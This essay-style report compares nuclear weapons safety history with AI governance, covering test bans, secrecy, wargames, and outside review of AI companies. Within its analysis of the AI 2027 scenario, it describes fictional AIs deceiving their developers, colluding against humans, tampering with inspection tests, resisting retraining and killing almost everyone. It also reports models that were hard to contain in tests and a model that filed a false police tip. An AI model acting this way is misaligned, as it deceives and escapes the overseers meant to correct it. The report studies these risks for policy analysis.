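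Kidder also pointed to improvements that needed no tests. Aircraft had been involved in 84 percent of the accidents with American nuclear weapons, so the government could stop flying warheads in peacetime and keep armed bombers away from busy runways. After the Drell panel reported, the Navy began loading Trident II missiles into submarines before attaching the warheads, so that a dropped missile could not set them off. Such measures reduced the danger, but Kidder accepted that they could not fully make up for the lack of insensitive explosive.

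### Safety tests that the law allowed but nobody held

In autumn 1992, the US Congress tried to reconcile a test ban with the need for safer warheads by passing *Public Law 102-377*. The law halted testing until July 1993, then allowed up to 15 tests, almost all of them for warheads that had received one of the three modern safety features. After 30 September 1996, the United States could not test unless another state did. By Kidder's estimate, 15 tests would have been enough.

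Marsh (1993), in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the US Navy, pointed out that the exception covered only warheads that would still be in the active stockpile in 1996. The armed services therefore had to commit to using an improved warhead before anyone could test it. The president also had to weigh the costs and benefits of a new safety feature for each warhead.

The government never used the exception. In *The President's Radio Address* of July 1993, Clinton (1993) said that more tests could make the weapons somewhat safer and more reliable. But he judged the existing weapons safe, and thought that American tests would lead other states to resume testing and weaken the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1993), he ordered preparations for possible tests in 1994 after China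 tested that October, but no American tests followed.

Marsh made a fuller case for a ban. He doubted that American tests had much direct influence on whether other countries sought nuclear weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty was due for renewal in 1995, and some of its members had made their support conditional on a test ban. He argued that it made little sense to lose the treaty over minor safety improvements. He also argued that a ban would make it harder for a new nuclear state to build a militarily useful arsenal, and would help the Russian government resist pressure to test again. Marsh was writing for the Navy, which had its own reason to welcome this conclusion, because redesigning its Trident warheads would have been disruptive.

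The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power* argued that a ban on American testing could encourage proliferation, because allies such as Germany and Japan would lose confidence in American protection and might want their own nuclear weapons. Neither country built any. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely and called for a test ban by 1996. Clinton's hope that other countries would follow the American moratorium was only partly fulfilled. China continued testing until 1996 and France resumed in 1995, but both then stopped and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force. Nobody knows how much the American moratorium contributed, but Clinton was probably right that the bargain would have been harder to reach if the United States had been testing.

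The United States kept making its arsenal safer, mostly by getting rid of old weapons. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, quotes Harold Smith, a Pentagon official, who told Congress in 1994 that the stockpile was becoming safer "simply because we are retiring older weapons". From 2006 the Air Force also moved W87 warheads, which had all three modern features, from retired missiles to some of its Minuteman IIIs. Kidder had proposed a similar exchange and allowed for one test of the warhead in its new setting, but the Air Force made the change without one.

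The Trident warheads kept their conventional explosive. A test ban made it harder to replace because, according to Kidder, any change to a warhead's explosive would need at least one nuclear test and perhaps many. Marsh warned that even small safety improvements could make people doubt that untested warheads would work. Under a ban, the most reliable design is therefore an unchanged one, even when engineers know how to make it safer. The loss of safety was modest, since these warheads had modern electrical protection and had to meet the one-point standard. The main remaining danger was an accident that scattered plutonium rather than one that destroyed a city.

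### What secrecy hid about the Chernobyl reactor

Test bans limit what engineers can learn, and secrecy can stop them from sharing what they already know. Secrecy did this before the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency largely agreed that year. The group's new report in 1992, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

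Operators stopped the reactor by lowering control rods that absorbed neutrons, the particles that sustain a chain reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so an emergency shutdown could briefly strengthen the reaction there.

Engineers had measured this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, the reactor's designers told the other plants and promised changes but did not make them, and the plants did not add the recommended precautions to their instructions. Apparently, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. An earlier warning came in 1975, when an accident damaged fuel in a reactor of the same type near Leningrad, but Chernobyl's staff did not know what had caused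 it. Nor had anyone made clear to them that leaving too few rods in the core could make the shutdown system itself dangerous.

Chernobyl shows that knowledge of a fault can exist inside a secretive system for years without reaching the people who need it. But secrecy explains only part of the accident, since the plants did receive a warning about the rods. INSAG-7 also did not clear the operators, who had brought the reactor into a condition their procedures did not cover. The case is an imperfect example of a conflict between stability and safety, because hiding a power station's faults did little to prevent a war.

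### Why secrecy protects some errors more than others

The American engineer Arthur Kantrowitz offered a general explanation in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have political, financial or personal reasons to defend. In open science, a critic can challenge a cherished error at a conference or in a journal, but a critic inside a secret project can't call on outside experts, so the dispute becomes a political struggle that the more powerful side usually wins. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, since officials don't have to justify their decisions to outsiders.

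Kantrowitz thought that the damage from secrecy builds up over time. Scientists who have worked in the open bring good habits to a secret project, which helps explain the success of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Those habits fade if the secrecy continues. A government may therefore see benefits at once and keep the secrecy long after the harm outweighs them.

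His essay gives few examples, and its claim about steady decline is the weakest part. Some intelligence agencies have worked in secret for decades and still made important discoveries. Many private companies develop products in secret without obviously getting worse at it, perhaps because customers and competitors eventually expose their mistakes. These cases fit the idea that secrecy does a fixed amount of harm about as well as the idea that the harm grows over time.

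American warheads provide better evidence for his distinction between errors. From 1974 onwards, people repeatedly warned about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. Its warhead lacked modern electrical protection, and a fire on the runway might have scattered plutonium or caused a nuclear explosion. The problem stayed secret, and many of the missiles stayed on alert. In May 1990 the *Washington Post* published a series of articles on warhead safety, and in June, 16 years after the first warnings, the defence secretary took the missile off alert. The directors of the weapons laboratories had also raised safety concerns at a congressional hearing that February, so the articles may not have been the only reason for his decision.

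Yet Los Alamos acted quickly in 1959 despite the secrecy. The designers reported their own mistake, and within about three months the president had agreed to the experiments. The Drell panel's findings help explain the difference. It found that the armed service that used a weapon always chaired the two main committees reviewing its safety, and that most of the members usually reported to that service. An officer who pressed a safety concern might harm their career. The panel told the House Armed Services Committee that each weapon needed a "red team" of critics from outside its design group, who could take unresolved disputes directly to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted designers to prove that a weapon was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence of danger. Such a system makes faults harder for officials to ignore and still keeps secrets from a rival.

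### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Some safety knowledge is more useful if a rival has it too. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States helped other nuclear states prevent accidents and unauthorised launches. Much of the study is about permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone without the right code from using a nuclear weapon.

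In the early 1960s, American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt such locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission could start a war as easily as an American officer could. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. The early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own version once they knew the principle, so neither side had to show the other a warhead.

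Later safety systems were more complicated, and engineers built them deep into the weapon. Sharing one would require specialists from both countries to work together and discuss how their warheads functioned. Those discussions might show the recipient how to build a better weapon and show the state offering help how to disable the recipient's weapons. In the 1990s the United States did not provide China with advanced locks, and accusations of Chinese spying ended contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Pakistan later worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons. American cooperation with Russia after the Cold War went further because scientists from the two countries' laboratories had built trust over years of working together.

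Ding argues that sharing complex technologies requires more trust because written instructions are not enough to transfer them. This explanation fits these cases well, although relations between the countries differed in many other ways. The Soviet case is the most informative because the superpowers cooperated around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Even bitter rivals can share a safety idea if the recipient can use it without further help. The same distinction may matter for AI, because a published method for testing models is much easier to share than help with examining a secret model.

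### Where the comparison with AI holds

A limit on AI training could cause the problem that Los Alamos faced in 1959. Suppose a developer finds that a widely used model hides its errors, and that only a large new training run would fix it. If an agreement forbids runs of that size, the developer can restrict the model's use, withdraw it, or accept the risk. Los Alamos could repair one warhead quickly because it happened to have already tested a safer version. AI developers could rely less on luck by keeping an older, thoroughly tested model ready as a replacement.

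The fate of the 15 permitted tests suggests that a safety exception may be difficult to use. An underground explosion was a public event that other states could treat as permission to test. A training run to remove a fault is not public in that way, so a safety exception in an AI agreement might be less embarrassing to use. But a rival might suspect that the developer was also making the model more capable, and counting chips could not show whether that was true.

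The comparison is weaker for keeping old designs safe. The United States still checks its warheads by testing parts from randomly chosen samples of each type (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2006). This works because a design stays the same for decades and hazards such as fire have changed little since 1968. A developer can also freeze a model, and copies of its weights are more alike than any two warheads. But companies replace their models often and connect them to new tools, and users keep giving them tasks they weren't tested on.

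Engineers also understand a warhead much better than they understand a frontier model. Sandia National Laboratories, which developed the strong and weak links, tries to make safety predictable even in an accident. Its engineers can test a switch by itself and calculate the chance that two independent switches will both fail. No one can yet separate the parts of an AI model like this. If a developer uses two similar models to check a third, all three may share the same blind spot, so multiplying their individual failure rates could underestimate the chance that they all fail. A warhead is also safe when it does nothing, but people want an AI model to be safe while it does useful work.

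Warhead experts were wrong about safety more than once. In 1959 they discovered that their safety tests had missed important points of detonation. In the late 1980s, three-dimensional computer simulations showed that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads in the stockpile than the experts had believed. The second discovery weakened the case for a test ban less, because by 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and could choose among several well-tested designs, whereas in 1958 it had stopped testing only three years after its first test of a boosted warhead.

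Frontier AI is closer to where nuclear weapons were in 1958. Its methods change quickly, and developers have few trusted designs to fall back on. An agreement that halted work at this stage could give researchers time to find faults, as the first moratorium did. The agreement would do more for safety if negotiators decided in advance which experiments and repairs to allow, instead of leaving a laboratory to seek secret permission after finding a problem.

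## What scenario exercises show

Scenario exercises deal with AI itself, unlike nuclear history, but the decisions in them are imaginary. Participants play governments, companies or officials in an invented crisis, and a facilitator tells them what follows from their choices. Nuclear strategists have long relied on such games because, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out, there has been no nuclear war between states to study. The results of a game include the players' reasons as well as their choices, and the reasons matter especially when the game is played only once or twice. A single session can reveal a danger that nobody had considered, but it can't predict what governments will do.

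### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a board game about the race to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session with 12 players, who were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, and within an hour the two countries were close to war.

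In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped create the game, reviewed 43 games with Shahar Avin and other colleagues, drawing on the experience of the facilitators who had run them over four years. Teams tended to race, which was destabilising. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete.

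That finding supports the view that calmer rivals build safer AI, but it doesn't show that a deal between them is enough. If 20 of 40 games included an agreement and all five good endings came from those 20, every good ending would have involved coordination, but three-quarters of the games with an agreement would still have ended badly. To learn how much an agreement helped, researchers would also need to count the failures and record whether each agreement covered safety or only the rivalry.

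The facilitators also shape what happens. In the Paris session, the moderator decided that an export ban made an invasion more likely. If the people who design and run a game believe that races are dangerous, players will probably reach the same conclusion, and running the game 43 times won't remove that bias. The games also have few players, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to give up an afternoon to play.

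*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a more controlled exercise, a set of crisis games run in early 2023 as a randomised trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival's military use of AI. Researchers could test AI agreements in the same way, by giving some groups a treaty with safety terms and others a treaty without them.

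### Deals in later exercises

One participant in a newer tabletop exercise played two versions of it. In the first, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the unusually competent and worried government, everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected real people to behave, and the AIs won easily. The participant noted that China had much less leverage than the United States.

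The pause in the first version was both a stabilising deal and a safety measure, because it stopped the race and the dangerous work. But each version was played only once, and the player in charge of the AI drew its goals from a range that included both aligned and misaligned ones, so some of the difference between the versions may have been luck. The organisers had also made the American government willing to make a deal, which is perhaps the hardest condition to achieve in reality.

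RAND has run many more exercises, but their format reveals less about deals. Participants act as the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. All the players advise the same government, so they can recommend an agreement, but there is no rival team to bargain over its terms or break it. The exercises therefore offer little evidence on whether a stabilising deal would include safety measures or replace them.

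Scenario exercises are more useful for showing how a safety failure could turn into an international crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs in which the recommended response depended on who the participants thought was behind an attack. If officials mistook a malfunctioning AI system for a foreign weapon, they might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Good relations between rivals would help, because each could ask the other what had happened and have some reason to believe the answer.

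*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on another exercise, mostly recommends ways to detect threats: monitoring the spread of dangerous AI, improving early warning of biological threats, and expanding intelligence and counterintelligence. One government can do all of this without a rival's consent, but more spying could make the rival more secretive, a reaction that a game with only one government can't show.

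### A peace treaty that AI systems enforce

In a written scenario, the writers choose all the moves that players would make in an exercise. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their most advanced model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

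In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. In November 2027 China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, later secretly agree to support each other against people, while each persuades its own country's armed forces to build new weapons. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together. Consensus-1 is supposed to serve both countries but instead serves the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

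In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and eventually build an aligned system, Safer-4. China's system is still misaligned. In July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that would betray China, and the two AIs write a peace treaty to hide the real terms. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while the Chinese government hears only about the treaty. Both countries again install Consensus-1, war becomes very unlikely, and people survive.

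| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| American AI at the time of the treaty | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Chinese AI at the time of the treaty | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| People who know the real terms | None | The White House |
| Who holds power afterwards | Consensus-1 | A small American committee, unless it gives up its power |

The treaty ends the rivalry in much the same way in both endings. The two countries replace their chips at the same pace, and in the slowdown ending the new chips can run only AIs that obey the treaty. Once most of a country's computing power runs the new system, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to defeat its own machines. The treaty can therefore work even if inspectors miss some hidden data centres and neither side trusts the other's intentions.

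But inspectors who confirm that a chip has been replaced learn nothing about the goals of the system running on it. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats say they can prove that the Chinese AI is misaligned if China lets them examine its weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then supply tests that China can run in its own data centres, and the AI passes, possibly because it has tampered with them. The transparency-security tradeoff applies here too, and is harder to manage because the AI may be helping to run its own inspection.

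In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 must enforce the treaty even if people later order it to stop or try to retrain it. This makes the treaty credible, because neither government can break it, but it also prevents them from correcting a mistake in the terms. Negotiators could add a procedure for both governments to amend the treaty together, but it would work only if Consensus-1 had actually been built to respect it. If it hadn't, the governments would have no older system to fall back on.

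*AI 2027* predicts that replacing the old AIs would always be tricky, but that designing a joint one, which is impossible today, would be easy once people knew how to align a superintelligence. The order of events therefore matters more than the treaty. In the race ending, people's last plausible chance of keeping control comes in December 2027, a month after the president turns down the pause. An agreement in November would have given researchers time to examine the American AI. The 2029 agreement removes the last reason for suspicion, and people grow more trusting with each week that passes without a disaster.

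Competition would not have protected them either. Only the Chinese AI was in a position to understand what its rival was doing, and by 2029 it had already joined that rival. Rivalry between states checks a misaligned AI only while people in at least one of those states control the systems they rely on.

None of this measures how likely such a treaty is. A story can make a long chain of events feel inevitable because each step seems reasonable. If ten steps each had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, all ten would happen only about 11 percent of the time, although other chains might lead to the same result. The scenario's writers did mean it as a forecast. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, but they recommend neither ending.

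### Dates and assumptions that may not hold

The crucial dates in *AI 2027* are still in the future, but they are no longer its authors' best guess. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

Two of the scenario's assumptions also matter for a treaty. *AI 2027* assumes that small hidden data centres could not compete with large monitored ones, because computing power limits AI research. But it also attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms, which can produce the same capabilities with less computing power. If algorithms kept improving after a treaty, a hidden data centre would become more dangerous over time.

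The story also begins with OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of other companies. If the real leading companies were closer together, one that stopped to investigate a suspicious model might fall behind within weeks, and an agreement among companies would matter more than in the story.

Kokotajlo's team later described the future it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent on solving alignment, distributing power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The stabilising deal comes with safety measures only because the team wrote them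 into the scenario. *Plan A* proposes what negotiators should ask for, and is not evidence that they would get it.

### Four courses compared

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four courses that governments might take and rates the danger of each in four areas. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use it to halt frontier development, perhaps for decades. In the second, the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence first and control AI worldwide. The third is a light-touch policy much like today's, which leaves development mostly to companies. The fourth is deterrence through threats of sabotage.

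| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threatened sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The last two rows show the clearest conflict between peace and AI safety. A government that moved from threatened sabotage to a light-touch policy would reduce the risk of war from high to medium. But companies would race and powerful models would spread, which would raise the risk of losing control of AI from medium to high and the risk of misuse from low to high.

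The halt has the lowest risk of war but a medium risk of entrenchment. Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, but think careful design and enforcement by several countries would make this less likely. The halt does at least as well as any other course in every column of the table, so the table gives no reason to reject it except the difficulty of achieving it, which they list separately.

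That result depends heavily on how they define the courses. The ratings are their own judgements and follow mainly from the general descriptions. Both work at MIRI, and they favoured a halt from the start. They assume the world has agreed to the halt, so its low risk of war is almost part of the definition. A halt that some countries rejected and others tried to impose by force would deserve a different rating.

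The national project's single rating of high risk for war likewise reflects the race more than its outcome, so it doesn't show how that risk could change. Rivals would have reason to attack during the race, but if the United States won, the risk of war might fall while the risk of entrenchment stayed high.

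## What secrecy at AI companies does to outside oversight

In *AI 2027*, ten people vote in private on whether to keep using a model that may be working against them. Real AI companies also make such decisions in private, so regulators, researchers and the public have to rely on the companies' own accounts of their models.

### What companies are protecting

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and can strip out its safeguards. Rivals can also imitate a model without breaking in, through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Some of the most valuable secrets are ideas, such as a cheaper way to train models, which an employee can take to a competitor without copying a file.

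States want these secrets too. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

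*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, defines five security levels by the strongest attack that each should stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
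| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state's cyber unit | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth security level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Companies seldom say which level they have reached. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed for roughly the third level, which would stop most criminal groups and corporate spies but not states that specifically targeted the company. In 2026 RAND was still publishing designs for a data centre that could resist the most capable governments, so such protection is probably not yet in ordinary use. If companies move up the scale, they will have to restrict access further.

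### How protection slows safety research

In 2025 a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, described how safety research would suffer under much stronger security. Researchers have no general theory that predicts how a model will behave, so they learn mostly by experimenting on the strongest one available. They try different kinds of safety training, see how the model responds, and look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor it. But every extra person with access creates another opportunity for theft, so a well-guarded company would let fewer people do this work.

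Those few would also work more slowly, because they would need approval for many experiments and software tools. If an experiment takes one day and approval takes another three, a researcher who could have run 20 experiments in a month will run five. The company might forbid some experiments altogether, such as those on a model's inner workings, which can produce large amounts of data that reveal something about the weights. Teams would see fewer of each other's results, so one might spend weeks on an approach that another had already found useless.

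The author still thinks strict security is worth its drawbacks, and considers them minimal for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. This is easiest to accept for model weights, which a company can't take back once they are stolen. It is harder to accept for incident reports and safety test results, because a thief couldn't use them to run the model. Strict security would also slow work on more capable models, which might give safety researchers more time. The author suspects it would hinder safety research more, but nobody has measured either effect.

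### What outsiders can see

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers had replaced many of the questions and some of the companies they scored. Readers also can't tell from the scores why companies disclose less. A company might hide its training data to keep rivals from copying it or to avoid being sued by authors.

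Outsiders know least about how AI companies use their own models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, points out that this use may start long before a model's release, which is when outside scrutiny tends to begin. A company could gain enormous power before any government noticed. The report recommends that companies decide in advance who may use an internal model and for what, and share some information about that use with selected outsiders. California now requires a little of this. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must send a state office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public has no right to see them.

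In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would keep the models away from most criminals, but outside researchers could not test the systems the companies relied on most. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. People outside the companies can't judge how serious the failures were because they have only insiders' accounts.

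Even an AI company may not know what its own models have done. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The case is weak evidence that secrecy hides incidents, because Anthropic did not know about this one at first either. But few people outside the company could have connected the tip to its model, so the police had to wait for Anthropic to look. In 2026, reviewers with deep access to OpenAI also found gaps in its monitoring.

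Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own risks is a clearer example of what secrecy hides from outsiders. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

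The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version left out how unsure the company was. After reading the private report, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

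### Whether openness makes the race worse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the main argument against openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If a leading developer publishes its methods, its competitors catch up, and it can no longer stop to fix problems without being overtaken. Suppose it finds a dangerous fault that will take four months to repair. With a six-month lead, it can repair the fault and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to one month, it has to choose between releasing a faulty model and losing the race. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, too, a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

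Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques would probably help, because every developer could use them. He also thought more openness might bring in outside researchers who care more about safety than about winning, and make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits. His worry about races applies most to source code and to scientific results that make models more capable.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, used to oppose openness for much the same reason as Bostrom. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains that he changed his mind because he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a company announces its progress, and he expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the US Congress, which might have overseen it, but not from the Soviet Union.

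Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected the delay to grow. During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe. An even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks. Such a group could easily defend a mistake that outsiders would have caught, as Kantrowitz argued about secret military projects. It could also use a well-behaved AI to seize power, a danger Kokotajlo says he had underestimated.

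He doesn't want companies to publish model weights. Instead, he proposes that:

- once models reach a certain level, companies publish the scores of their best internal ones;
- at least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model that a company uses internally;
- companies publish a "safety case", an argument with evidence that they are not endangering the public, and keep it up to date;
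- employees may criticise that case in public without asking permission.

He estimates that this would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and looking for misalignment. He admits that some dangerous people would learn certain things sooner, but thinks governments and companies exaggerate this harm.

Commenters on Kokotajlo's essay on the forum LessWrong raise several difficulties with openness. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so openness might help them more than it helps China. A published score can show competitors which line of research works and help them raise money to pursue it. Access to the model would let them distil it. Another concern is that if the most careful companies open up first, the most reckless ones will learn from them and give nothing back.

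Misuse was easier to address than the fear of concentrated power. One participant doubted that companies would share models without safeguards, since they do not share them even with academics. After others pointed out that companies could monitor how researchers used the models, a participant agreed that this could work well, especially if people also audited about 0.1 percent of the conversations. On concentrated power, one critic argued that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligent AI will hold the power, even if everyone else knows what is happening. If the developers inform the president, for example, power only moves from them to the president.

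Much of the dispute depends on what a company does with a lead. One reply is that American companies might not spend more on safety even if their competitors were further behind, in which case secrecy would protect a lead that does nothing for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a little evidence that they would spend more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. But he is describing his own company, and companies that used a lead for other purposes have no reason to say so.

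Secrecy also slows the spread of safety methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who study competitors' public reports to learn how those companies train and monitor models. Companies find it hard to share such details privately, for legal and social reasons. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the public reports are therefore the main way they learn from each other, but usually leave out the practical details another company would need. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists with less to gain from going fast can draw their own conclusions and everyone can judge the investigators' work.

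Her proposal fits Bostrom's view that openness about safety is the safest kind. In practice, though, the two kinds of information overlap. How much AI is speeding up a company's research is among the most important facts about the risk of losing control, but it also lets rivals judge how well the company's methods work.

### Reviewers inside the company

Embedded evaluators can examine a company's secrets without making them public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to hosting such evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other companies. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

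Later that month, the White House persuaded more of the industry to accept outside review. On 29 September President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control:

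1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies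 over regulating them. The accord does not require an auditor to work inside the company, and under the four layers the auditor's findings go to the board, not to the public.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

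METR's 2026 reviews show what such terms mean in practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one of Anthropic's arguments under older terms. The first major study under the new approach was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

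| Subject of the review | What METR saw | What a company could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal AI systems at four companies | Their strongest internal models and other private information | Leave without explanation, or redact private information about itself | Some supporting details disappeared, but METR considered few of them important |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic | The company's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review | No redactions |
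| How fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact private information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

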